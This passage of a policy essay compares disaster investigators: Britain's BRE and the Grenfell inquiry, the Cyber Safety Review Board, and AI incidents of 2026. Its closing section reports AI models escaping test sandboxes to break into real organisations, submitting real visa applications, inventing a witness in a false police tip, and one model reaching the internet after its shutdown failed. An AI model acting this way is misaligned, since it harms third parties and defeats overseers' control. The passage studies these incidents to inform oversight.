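By March 2026, NIST had opened only five investigations under the 2002 Act. By contrast, Britain's main fire investigator, the Building Research Establishment (BRE), reported on 511 fires in the year to July 2012, with a budget that allowed about 15 minutes for each. It visited some of the more serious ones and ran its own large fire tests. This work gave it good evidence that some kinds of cladding, the outer skin fixed to a building's walls, could carry fire up a tower in minutes. But official guidance still appeared to allow such cladding in 2017, when a fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people.

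BRE had been the national centre for building science for 80 years when the government privatised it in 1997. After that it had to win commercial clients and bid for government research contracts, according to Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 25*. It investigated fires for the department in charge of building rules, now the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG), and helped that department write its fire guidance. It also tested products for manufacturers, who used the results to sell those products.

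### The fire and the public inquiry

Grenfell Tower was a concrete block of flats that had been largely impervious to fire until its owners refurbished it and covered it in panels. Each panel had two thin aluminium sheets around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. Just before 1 a.m. on 14 June 2017, a fire started in a kitchen, reached the panels and spread over the building within a few hours. The panels were the "primary cause" of that rapid spread, according to Inside Housing's *Catastrophic fire test in 2002 meant government should have had no doubt*.

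The government set up a public inquiry under the Inquiries Act 2005, chaired by Sir Martin Moore-Bick, a retired judge. The chair of such an inquiry can order people to testify and hand over documents, and it is a crime to ignore the order without a reasonable excuse. Like a NIST team, the inquiry could not rule on legal liability, but the Act required it not to hold back findings from which others might infer liability. Hearings on the background to the fire stopped for about five weeks in 2020 while the Attorney General gave an undertaking that witnesses' evidence would not be used to prosecute them.

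Moore-Bick, Akbor and Istephan (2024) published their final report more than seven years after the fire. They had held 312 days of hearings on how the building became so dangerous, streamed them online and published the documents used as evidence. Sending draft criticisms to 247 people and organisations and considering the replies took about a year. NIST has less need for that step because it does not assign blame.

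A NIST team looks mainly for a physical cause. The British inquiry could also ask officials what they had known about cladding, when they had learned it and why they had not acted. But many of the events were more than 15 years old, and several witnesses could not recall reports they had written or approved.

### The earlier warnings

Approved Document B is the government's guidance on fire safety in buildings. Builders do not have to follow it, but doing so is evidence that they have obeyed the law, and many in the industry treated it as a rulebook. For the outer walls of tall buildings, it relied on a rating called Class 0, originally devised for the linings of rooms. A panel could earn the rating in small laboratory tests of how flames spread over its surface and how much heat it gave off. A panel with this rating could still burn, because its aluminium surface could cover a plastic core.

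| | Fire or test | What BRE told the department | What happened to the guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Knowsley Heights, Merseyside: fire climbs 11 storeys of plastic cladding; nobody dies | The gap behind the panels had no fire barriers; nothing about whether the panels could burn | Stronger advice on barriers; panels to be Class 0 on both sides |
| 1994 | Full-scale tests of ten cladding systems | Small tests do not reflect the danger of a whole system | No change |
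| 1999 | Garnock Court, Scotland: fire climbs plastic cladding; one person dies | The cladding spread the fire; nothing about its failure to meet Class 0 | A large-scale test becomes an alternative to Class 0 |
| 2001 | Full-scale test of aluminium panels with a polyethylene core | The panels met Class 0 but did badly in other tests | No change |
| 2005 | The Edge, Salford: fire climbs panels with a polystyrene core | Following the guidance would not have slowed the fire | Vague new wording on "filler material"; a warning about Class 0 disappears |
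| 2009 | Lakanal House, London: six people die | A short early report, then poor test results by telephone | No change |

BRE made its first serious mistake while it still belonged to the government. The panels at Knowsley Heights had a Class 0 rating, and Moore-Bick and colleagues concluded that BRE's investigators had probably taken this to mean the panels could not burn. The investigators therefore concentrated on the missing barriers. The department was paying for similar cladding on other towers at the time, and its press office asked colleagues to "play down the issue of the fire".

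The 1994 tests should have corrected the mistake. Raymond Connolly, a BRE scientist, used a nine-metre-high rig to test the kinds of cladding system then in use. In one test, flames climbed Class 0 panels to the top of the rig within 15 minutes. Fire barriers were not completely effective in any test. Connolly concluded that small-scale tests were inadequate on their own, and BRE published his report for the department. Brian Martin, who later managed the fire safety guidance day to day, told the inquiry that he had never seen it.

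After the Garnock Court fire, BRE wrote two confidential reports for the local council and a separate report for the department. The council's reports described a test in which the panels burned so violently that they put the equipment at risk. BRE told the council that the panels had probably never met Class 0, and suggested using non-combustible materials wherever possible. Its report for the department repeated most of the first council report almost word for word, but left out that suggestion and every reference to Class 0. Moore-Bick and colleagues thought that someone had probably removed the references deliberately, but could not find out who or why.

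A parliamentary committee also looked into cladding after the fire. In December 1999 it recommended that all cladding either be entirely non-combustible or pass a large-scale test, which BRE had developed from Connolly's work. It warned the government not to wait for a fire that killed many people before acting. The department made the large-scale test optional and kept Class 0. The note asking the minister, Nick Raynsford, to approve this response did not mention the committee's view that untested cladding should be non-combustible, though Raynsford was confident he had read its report.

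### The 2001 test

The department did pay BRE for more research. The committee had wanted local authorities to review the country's existing buildings, but BRE sent out only 45 questionnaires and received 13 useful replies. In one, the engineering firm WS Atkins said that flames generally spread quickly where aluminium panels with combustible cores came apart. The inquiry found no evidence that anyone asked the firm for details.

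BRE next ran the official small-scale tests on 11 products sold as Class 0. Only four met the standard, including an aluminium panel with a polyethylene core, the type later used at Grenfell.

BRE then mounted that panel on a full-scale test wall and lit a fire at the bottom. A system failed if temperatures at set heights stayed above 600 °C for at least 30 seconds during the first 15 minutes. This system exceeded the limit within three minutes. After five minutes, the flames were 20 metres high, about twice the height of the test rig, and BRE's staff soon put the fire out.

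Sarah Colwell, who led the project, was shocked. She took a sample of the panel to Martin, who then divided his week between BRE and the department. Colwell and her colleague Debbie Smith understood that such panels were unsuitable for tall buildings. But BRE's report of September 2002 called the product an "aluminium sheet" and suggested only that its poor results might need further consideration, given that the guidance relied on Class 0.

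Anthony Burd, the official responsible for the project, knew the panels had produced a fierce, fast fire. He thought the law already ruled them out on tall buildings because it required outer walls to resist the spread of fire. He also wanted the pass mark for the large-scale test to exclude them. But builders could avoid the large-scale test by choosing Class 0 panels. The inquiry found no evidence that the department tried to find out which buildings had the panels, warned the industry or considered withdrawing Class 0. Neither BRE nor the department contacted the makers of the seven products that had failed to meet their advertised rating.

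The test results became public only after the Grenfell inquiry had begun. Moore-Bick and colleagues found no evidence that officials had deliberately hidden them, and thought that people had forgotten them. At a meeting in June 2017 to advise the government on Grenfell's cladding, neither Smith nor Martin mentioned the test. If they had forgotten it, that is a strong argument for publishing such results at once, because fire engineers and insurers could not remind the department of a test they didn't know about.

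### Why the warnings changed so little

There is good evidence that commercial pressure affected BRE's work for manufacturers. For many years BRE was the only British organisation able to run the large-scale cladding test, which it had designed. In a 2007 test, insulation made by Kingspan kept burning after BRE put out the flame source. BRE told Kingspan this privately but, as the company wished, wrote in its report only that the whole system had failed.

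According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, the manager of BRE's test hall advised another manufacturer, Celotex, in 2014 on how to improve its system after a failed test. The manager denied giving this advice. Celotex added fire-resistant boards for the second test, which it passed. The manager knew about the boards, but BRE's reports did not mention them. Celotex's insulation was later used on Grenfell Tower. BRE had never trained the manager in what impartiality required. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which checks that laboratories are competent, was supposed to watch a live cladding test every four years but watched only one between 2008 and 2016.

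However, commercial pressure does not explain everything. BRE misunderstood the Knowsley Heights fire before it was privatised, and its client for the 2001 test was the government.

The budget for BRE's contract to investigate fires stayed at around £100,000 a year from 2006 to 2017, so BRE relied mostly on news reports. It had no legal right to enter a burned building. In August 2010, there was a fire at Sudbury House, a 24-storey London block with the same type of panel as Grenfell. BRE's summary did not mention that the cladding had burned, although a video posted online on the day of the fire showed flames climbing the outside. BRE and the department were also looking for patterns, so they gave little weight to a single severe fire until there were others like it.

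The department could also stop an investigation. It ended BRE's work at Lakanal House 25 days after the fire, before BRE had tested the panels or reviewed the guidance. Officials preferred to leave the matter to the police and the fire brigade, and Martin was worried about the cost. But the police and fire brigade were mainly trying to find out whether anyone had broken the rules, and could not be relied on to ask whether the rules were adequate. From 2012, the department told BRE not to make policy recommendations unless asked, and apparently it never asked.

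Even within these limits, BRE could have written more plainly. From 2001 to 2015, every final research report under the contract contained the same paragraph assuring the department that the rules were effective, including the report covering the Salford fire, which had shown that they were not. After the Lakanal House panels did badly in tests for the police and fire brigade, BRE told Martin the results by telephone but never sent them to the department in writing.

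The officials' failure to act was probably the most important cause, because they did nothing even after a warning as clear as the parliamentary committee's recommendation, which was public and specific. After 2010, ministers wanted to cut regulation, which made new rules unwelcome. The department also left much of the decision-making to Martin, a relatively junior official. By February 2016, the department knew that people in the industry feared builders were routinely using the panels on tall buildings. A blunter report from BRE in 2002 would have made inaction harder to defend, but it might not have changed the guidance.

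BRE reported directly to the officials who wrote the guidance, and they could have amended it at any time after consultation. The delay therefore cannot be blamed on a long process for turning findings into rules either, like the one NIST's recommendations must go through. The officials did amend the guidance in 2006, after the Salford fire, but they added the term "filler material" in the last few weeks without consulting anyone. They meant the term to include the cores of cladding panels, but many builders thought it covered only insulation. A consultation might well have exposed this misunderstanding.

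### How NIST differs

NIST does not sell product certification, so a manufacturer cannot respond to a critical report by switching to another certifier. NIST's building teams also have legal powers and a duty to publish that BRE lacked, and no client can end their work after 25 days. But NIST's AI centre still depends on companies' cooperation.

NIST shares one of BRE's conflicts of interest, because its staff help to write standards they may later have to examine. BRE's manual on cladding illustrates the danger. The 1988 edition warned that the small tests gave information only about surfaces. Colwell and Martin left that warning out of the 2003 edition, and neither could give the inquiry a satisfactory explanation. Moore-Bick and colleagues thought commercial considerations had probably played a part.

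BRE's approach also had an advantage over NIST's, because it covered fires like the one at Sudbury House. That fire was a warning, but as far as BRE's report shows it killed no one, and NIST might well have decided that such a fire did not justify a team. A well-funded programme that looked briefly at hundreds of fires could find the few that deserve a full investigation.

### The responses and the reforms

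BRE said in its defence that its job was to give evidence to the department, which was responsible for deciding what to do with it. Inside Housing reported that Smith told the inquiry it was up to the department to release the 2001 results. That may fairly describe the contract, but it does not explain why BRE described such an alarming test so mildly. After the final report, BRE expressed sympathy for the bereaved and promised to review the findings and work with the government on a new testing regime.

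The government accepted the inquiry's findings in February 2025. It accepted 49 of the 58 recommendations in full and nine in principle, according to Edwin Coe's *The Government’s Annual Report 2026 on its response to the Grenfell Tower*. The UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) lists 30 of 61 recommendations as complete, including three from the inquiry's first phase in the total of 61. The government expects to finish the rest by the end of 2029.

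Some reforms came much sooner. In 2018 the government banned combustible materials from the outer walls of new residential buildings over 18 metres tall. Repairs to existing buildings are taking longer. At the end of July 2026, the government was monitoring 4,697 residential buildings over 11 metres tall with unsafe cladding, and builders had finished repairing 1,833 of them.

The inquiry's first recommendation was to create a single construction regulator. The Building Safety Regulator, which became a separate body in January 2026, will be its foundation. The lawyer Tresham wrote that the single regulator is not expected before 2028.

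MHCLG's *The Single Construction Regulator Prospectus* (2025) accepts ten of the twelve functions that the inquiry proposed for the regulator. The Construction Index reported that the regulator will oversee product testing and certification but will not do either itself. The inquiry had in effect called for state certification, according to The Construction Index's *Grenfell report exposes BRE post privatisation failings*.

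One reasonable argument for the government's choice is that a regulator that had certified a panel would have to judge its own work if the panel later burned. But if manufacturers keep paying the laboratories that test their products, the conflict of interest that affected BRE will remain, and much will depend on how strict the oversight is. MHCLG also plans some public testing capacity for products that raise particular safety concerns. The government has begun to release older research, including *Research into construction product standards and testing*, a study finished in 2020.

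The twelve functions do not include investigating building disasters. The regulator will research fire safety, collect information and exchange it with fire services, so it could take over some of what BRE was supposed to do. But Britain still seems to have no permanent equivalent of NIST's teams, and another disaster on the scale of Grenfell would probably lead to another public inquiry.

A public inquiry disbands after it reports, so it has no staff who can spend years promoting its recommendations the way NIST's engineers did after the Joplin tornado. A parliamentary committee is considering how Parliament could check whether governments carry out what inquiries recommend. It has taken evidence from people including Keith Conradi, a former head of Britain's air accident investigation branch, and should finish in early 2027.

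## The Cyber Safety Review Board, 2022 to 2025

The investigators at NIST and BRE dealt with physical things. The closest American precedent for investigating failures of software, including AI systems, is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which examined major computer break-ins from 2022 until the government dismissed its members in January 2025. The Board could not compel evidence and had no full-time investigators. Even so, its last report severely criticized Microsoft.

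### An old idea, and how software differs

In 1991 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, proposed a national collection of computer security incidents. Its report mentioned the NTSB, and for the next thirty years security experts kept calling for something similar for computers. In 2016 two of them, Steven Bellovin and Adam Shostack, suggested an investigation into why nobody had acted, according to the Belfer Center's *Workshop Organization and Format*.

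Interest revived in December 2020, when a security firm discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, whose software many federal agencies used to manage their networks. In spring 2021 the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, brought more than 70 experts together online to work out how a "cyber NTSB" might operate.

The participants disagreed about whether there was anything to investigate. Some senior people from the technology industry said that the causes of major incidents and the remedies were already known. Another participant asked why, in that case, there were so many different security standards. One participant shared a peer-reviewed paper on the causes of five incidents. Another, who had been an expert witness in a lawsuit over one of them, replied that the paper was wrong and that the facts of the case had never become public.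 That exchange is a good argument for a public investigator, because even specialists were learning from an account that may have been false.

The Belfer Center also described why companies' own investigations rarely fill the gap. A company that has been hacked mostly wants to get the intruder out and restore service at the lowest cost. If it looks deeper, it often hires investigators through a law firm to keep their findings confidential, and the risk of a lawsuit gives it a reason not to find out too much. Airlines and aircraft makers also face lawsuits, but they work in a heavily regulated industry where failures kill people, while the software industry was largely unregulated.

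The other big difference is that cyber incidents usually have an attacker. Most air crashes are accidents, and when one looks deliberate the FBI takes over from the NTSB. If a cyber board handed over its deliberate cases, it would have few left. Attackers delete evidence, and they can read the published report and change their methods. It is also hard to say whether a missing defence would have stopped them or whether they would have found another way in. NIST could test the effect of sprinklers by burning a copy of The Station nightclub with and without them, because a fire does not adapt its methods to get past a defence. An AI agent that breaks its limits without instructions falls somewhere in between, since it may have no human attacker behind it but can still try a second route when the first is blocked.

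### A board of people with other jobs

President Biden created the Board by executive order in May 2021, as the workshop was finishing. The order put it in the Department of Homeland Security and required it to review significant incidents affecting federal civilian systems or systems outside government. The department established it that September, according to CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report on Summer 2023 Microsoft Online Exchange Incident*, and named the first 15 members in February 2022.

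The members included senior officials from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Justice Department, along with security specialists from companies such as Google, Verizon and Palo Alto Networks. Robert Silvers, an under secretary at Homeland Security, chaired the Board, and Heather Adkins of Google was the deputy chair. All the members had other jobs. The Board could not subpoena anyone, so it depended on companies agreeing to talk.

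In *Research Questions*, the part of their report that advised the new Board, the workshop's organisers warned that its reviews of private companies were likely to be adversarial and that the order did not give it the authority to conduct them. They suggested that it start with the government's own failures over SolarWinds, because the President could order federal agencies to cooperate. They wanted a dedicated investigation team, and estimated that a major incident at one large organisation might occupy a dozen forensic experts for several months. They also wanted a public manual for cyber investigations, like the NTSB's, and thought NIST might write it.

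They advised Congress not to give such investigations to regulators, since an investigator must be free to criticise the regulations and the people who enforce them. This advice would not rule out NIST, which is not a regulator.

### Log4j and Lapsus$

The executive order had directed the Board to start with SolarWinds. The Board took up a newer problem instead and never published a review of SolarWinds.

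Log4j is free software that many programs use to record what they do. In December 2021 its developers disclosed a flaw that let an attacker take over a server by sending it a line of text for Log4j to record. The Board spoke to about 80 organisations and individuals and published its report in July 2022. It traced the flaw to a feature that a contributor had proposed in 2013, and predicted that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer. Attackers seemed to have used the flaw less than many experts had feared, but the Board could not measure this properly because few organisations had to report attacks.

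The second report, published in August 2023, covered Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, several of them teenagers, who had broken into companies including Nvidia, Okta and Uber. They used fairly simple methods, such as bribing or tricking employees and persuading phone companies to move victims' numbers to SIM cards the hackers controlled, which let them receive the victims' login codes. The Board recommended that companies stop relying on codes sent by text message and that regulators make phone companies check SIM transfers more carefully. The Federal Communications Commission adopted rules on these transfers three months later, but it had first proposed them in 2021, so the Board's report was only part of the reason for them.

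### The stolen Microsoft key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read email in Microsoft's Exchange Online service. They got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations, as ITPro's *Microsoft slammed for "cascade of security failures" during 2023 email breach response* reported. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to Urgent Communications' *Microsoft Exchange state-linked hack entirely preventable, cyber review board finds*. The Board published its report in April 2024. Microsoft had cooperated, and the Board could answer most of the technical questions.

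| Question | What the Board could establish |
|---|---|
| How did the hackers get into the mailboxes? | They forged login credentials using a secret Microsoft signing key from 2016 |
| Why did such an old key still work? | Microsoft had stopped replacing these keys by hand after an outage in 2021, and had no automatic system |
| Why did a key for personal accounts open government ones? | The email service did not check which kind of account the key was for |
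| Who noticed? | The State Department, from detailed logs that it paid Microsoft extra to receive |
| How and when did the hackers get the key? | Unknown |

Microsoft considered 46 hypotheses about the theft of the key, including that the hackers had a quantum computer. In September 2023 it told the public that the key had probably leaked when a system crashed and saved a copy of its memory. Microsoft had never found a saved copy containing the key. It also no longer had logs that could show anyone taking the key, because it did not keep them long enough. It corrected its statement only in March 2024, after the Board repeatedly asked about it.

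A subpoena would not have recovered those logs. On this question the Board's lack of legal power mattered less than the absence of any rule requiring Microsoft to keep them. NIST's engineers had a similar problem with the lost steel at the World Trade Center, but they could at least infer what had happened from photographs and physics. (Which records an AI company would need to keep is a separate question.)

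The Board looked beyond the technical cause. It concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate, in a passage quoted in *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (Schneier, 2024). It also criticised the company's lack of transparency. NIST would be unlikely to write this about a building's owner, but the Board had a practical reason to do so. If it had reported only that an old key still worked, Microsoft could have replaced the key and considered the matter closed.

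Microsoft had begun its main reform programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, five months before the report. It had also agreed before the report to give federal agencies more detailed logs at no extra charge. In May 2024 it expanded the initiative and tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. In June its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every issue the Board had raised. Microsoft later moved its signing keys into secure hardware that replaces them automatically, and set a two-year minimum for keeping important security logs.

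The Board had urged Microsoft to publish its plans for reform, which made it easier for outsiders to follow what the company did. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, wrote that he had seen a significant effort by Microsoft to improve. His opinion is an informed one, since he had served on the Board and had recently led cybersecurity at the National Security Agency. But most of the evidence about the reforms comes from Microsoft, and nobody on the Board had to tell Congress every year which recommendations had been carried out, as NIST's Director must.

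### The argument over independence and subpoenas

Three witnesses discussed the Board's design at a Senate hearing in January 2024 (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *The Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024). Tarah Wheeler, who runs a security company and had helped to write the Belfer report, was the most critical. She said that if the NTSB were set up like the Board, the head of the aviation regulator, Boeing's chief pilot and a Delta executive would investigate air crashes. She thought the Board's first two reports were bland, and suggested that after a plane crash it might have concluded that the pilot flew into the ground and should not do it again. She attributed the blandness to the requirement that members reach a consensus.

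Wheeler wanted an independent civilian agency with full-time investigators and subpoena power. She opposed giving that power to the Board as it was structured, because members from industry could seem to be using it against competitors and officials could seem to be using it to regulate indirectly.

John Miller spoke for the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group of 80 technology companies. The companies were themselves divided over having security firms on the Board. Some thought the Board needed these firms' knowledge because they saw more of the world's attacks than anyone else. Others worried about being judged by a rival, and Miller warned that subpoenas might add to that worry. He also wanted published criteria for choosing cases, and a guarantee that nobody could use what a company told the Board in a lawsuit or an enforcement action. That guarantee would be broader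 than the protection in the 2002 Act, which covers only NIST's reports.

Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, replied that a board with no possible conflicts of interest would know too little about the systems it investigated. He proposed a core of full-time members, with substitutes for anyone who had to step aside. Like Miller, he wanted clear criteria for choosing cases. He also thought the Board wasted its position by studying particular groups of attackers, which others already did. This was a fair criticism of the Lapsus$ review. According to The Washington Times (2024), Herr disagreed with Miller about subpoenas, which he thought were useful where a company had profits to protect.

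The Microsoft report came out less than three months later. It was not bland, and it is better evidence against Wheeler's complaint about consensus than against her complaint about conflicts. Adkins, whose employer competes with Microsoft, did not take part, and Dmitri Alperovitch became acting deputy chair for the review. But Alperovitch had co-founded, and since left, CrowdStrike, a security company that also competes with Microsoft. His position illustrates Herr's point that experts with no such ties are hard to find. A company that disliked the findings could have used these connections to attack them, and full-time investigators would have made that harder.

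### The dismissal

The Department of Homeland Security asked Congress in 2023 to establish the Board in law and give it a limited subpoena power. Congress had not done so when President Trump took office on 20 January 2025. That day the department's acting secretary, Benjamine Huffman, ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees, including the Board, citing a need to eliminate the misuse of resources.

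The Board was reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that had broken into several of the largest American phone companies, and had published no findings when the new administration dismissed all its members. That left nobody to complete the review. The administration was entitled to choose its own advisers, and some of the officials on the Board would have left with the previous administration anyway, but these are reasons to replace members gradually or after they finish a case.

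Ending the Board's work required no court ruling or vote of Congress, because the Board existed only under an executive order and its members served at the department's discretion. Britain's housing department had ended BRE's work on the Lakanal House fire almost as easily. A new administration could also replace NIST's Director or deny an investigation funding, but the 2002 Act would still require NIST to publish a report on any investigation it completed.

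### The bills of 2026

After AI agents run by several companies broke into outside systems in 2026, members of Congress returned to the idea. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill in September to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. As described in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the bill would correct most of the old Board's weaknesses. The President would appoint five members for five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, with no more than three from one party. The new board could subpoena witnesses and would have its own engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts, but it would not assign legal fault.

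Markey's board would review attacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, as well as near-misses and gaps in federal oversight. It would coordinate with the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes NIST. The criteria for a review may be too narrow. If an agent escaped from a test and copied files from a private company, the board might have no clear authority to investigate, even if the same cause could affect every AI developer.

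A bipartisan bill to create a cyber and AI review board followed in November, amid a series of technology outages (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board amid series*). Lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for the federal government's own AI agents and closer coordination between CISA and technology companies. Support from both parties should give the November bill a better chance than Markey's. Outages can happen without an attacker, so a board that covered them would be closer to the NTSB than the old one was.

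A statute would protect a board better than an executive order did, but not completely. A week after Huffman's memo, President Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which Congress had created by statute, and left it without enough members to open new investigations. A five-member AI board could also lose its quorum if a president removed members or left seats empty. A NIST investigation does not need a quorum, and NIST employees can continue the technical work when the agency's leadership changes.

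## The AI control incidents of 2026 and the federal guidance

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed three of the break-ins that revived interest in a review board. In each case, a Claude model taking a cybersecurity test got into the systems of a real organisation. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the model connected to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case that September.

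Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model read, wrote and did. The search missed a batch of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, and found the fourth case in the missed batch. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. AI investigators use transcripts as evidence, roughly as NIST's engineers use steel and concrete, but the transcripts belong to the company whose system failed.

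The incidents Anthropic disclosed in October did much less damage than the break-ins, but they prompted the White House to demand immediate disclosure from every AI company.

### Twenty visa applications

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes several kinds of misbehaviour by Claude models. Some models submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and others ran commands on an outside server or accessed data that they should have paid for. Anthropic wrote that some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies, that it had notified each agency, and that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It did not name the organisations and gave less detail than it otherwise would have, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

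Most details of the visa applications therefore come from other sources. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, got their figures from a State Department official. A model under test had submitted one non-immigrant visa application in May and 19 in August, using the form on the department's public website. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the department on 8 October. The official said the department processed none of the applications and its systems were never compromised.

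Hoefer (2026) described the immediate cause in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but when that copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted it incomplete.

This explains how the model came to the real form, but not why it went ahead. It could have stopped and reported that the practice form was missing. An investigator would want to know whether its training had encouraged it to continue, and whether its instructions mentioned real websites. She would also ask why there was one application in May and 19 in August. Anthropic may have run the test more often, and its records should show whether it did.

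### A false tip to the police

In the other case, Anthropic had asked the model Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page concerned an unsolved homicide and had a police tip form. The page contained no description of the killer, but the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named there, and submitted this to the Philadelphia police.

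The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police in early October. The police said the tip had gone to spam and nobody had investigated it. They still called the delay "unacceptable" and pointed out that such cases involve real victims and grieving families, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported.

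Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and then no more than 11 to tell the police. A rule requiring companies to report incidents as soon as they discover them would therefore have shortened the delay by at most 11 days.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the cause Anthropic published. The model had instructions not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". This explanation is probably true, and the gap is easy to fix, but a ban on forms would not change whatever led the model to invent a witness. An inquiry that stopped at the missing instruction could make a mistake similar to BRE's after the fire at Knowsley Heights, when it concentrated on the missing fire barriers and overlooked the panels that burned.

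### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had its own incident on 20 September, when a research model in training gained limited internet access. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November.

The model was working on a search task and should have seen only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI had relied on a safety case, a written, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough. OpenAI acknowledged that this argument had rested on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt.

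The monitoring flagged the problem within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI has since built a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, and it now runs its most advanced training without live internet access.

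Anthropic also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. Turning off access is a sensible precaution because it works whatever the cause was. But customers want agents that can use the internet, so the companies still need to know why the models acted as they did.

### Who could check the explanations

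| | Visa applications | Police tip | OpenAI's training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | One in May, 19 in August | 18 July | 20 September |
| Detection | Late September | 28 September | Within 15 minutes |
| Notification | State Department on 8 October, public on 9 October | Police in early October, public on 9 October | Public by 26 September |
| Who investigated | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
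| Who held the evidence | Anthropic had the logs, the State Department the applications | Anthropic had the logs, the police the tip | OpenAI |
| Published cause | The practice form failed to load | Instructions did not rule out forms | A gap in network restrictions |
| What an outsider could check | That it happened, but not why | That it happened, but not why | Very little |

Anthropic and OpenAI each investigated their own models. The State Department and the police could confirm what had arrived and when, but had no records of the model's instructions or the steps that led it to the form. Anthropic still had its logs, unlike Microsoft after the theft of its signing key, and would not have found the tip without them.

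Outsiders have had more access to some other incidents. Anthropic altered the transcript of one break-in to make it clearer that the target was real, and found that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, still attacked it. Anthropic published that transcript so that others could build on its analysis, but Anthropic chose which transcript to release.

The UK AI Security Institute, which evaluates models for the British government, had evidence of an incident because it had run the test in which the incident occurred. It was testing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5 and had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute published an incident report on 4 August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October, alongside an independent report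 on the institute's website.

Readers could therefore compare the company's account with others. But the institute was reporting on a test it had designed, and it had chosen to allow internet access, which it no longer does by default. NIST would face a similar conflict of interest if it investigated an accident in one of its own tests.

OpenAI has begun to let outside groups evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, without waiting for an incident. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the first groups and has protocols for on-site work, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Assessors who already know the systems could be very useful after an incident, but OpenAI chose them and sets the terms of their work.

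### The White House demand

On the day Anthropic published its report, the leaders of the White House's new Super Intelligence Force announced that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. They told Anthropic to help the affected organisations and "any harmed Americans". They wrote that "this notification and remediation process is not optional" in a statement that Curi and colleagues published in full.

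The statement cited a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies but no law, and it did not specify a penalty for failing to report incidents. A few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a reporting process for companies.

The task force also called the use of government systems "fraudulent". Fraud normally requires an intention to deceive, so the word implies a kind of judgement that NIST's building teams avoid. A NIST team would have asked what produced the false statements and whether other companies' models would do the same.

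### NIST's workshop

NIST was already working on AI incidents before any of this became public. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government had told NIST to help bring AI into the standards and equipment of incident response teams, and on 14 May 2026 NIST held a workshop on the subject.

*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), which opened the workshop, proposed two categories of incident: attacks on AI systems, such as stealing a model or corrupting its training data, and harm caused by AI systems through misuse or malfunction. Its examples of malfunction included failures in critical infrastructure and chatbots that encourage a user's delusions. NIST planned to update its cybersecurity advice for attacks on AI and write new recommendations for misuse and malfunction.

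The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, separated three activities in its slides for the workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The three were incident reporting, incident response and information sharing, meaning the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments. The slides had no heading for a fourth activity, an independent inquiry into the cause of an incident.

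NIST invited speakers from Google, Amazon Web Services, the security firm CrowdStrike and the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of AI failures. It published the findings on 2 November as Internal Report 8621. The report surveys participants' views on current practice, gaps in preparation, and who should do what after an incident, but does not study particular failures. The next steps NIST listed include revising SP 800-61, its main guide to cybersecurity incidents, and creating new resources to help model developers prepare.

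### The ten practices

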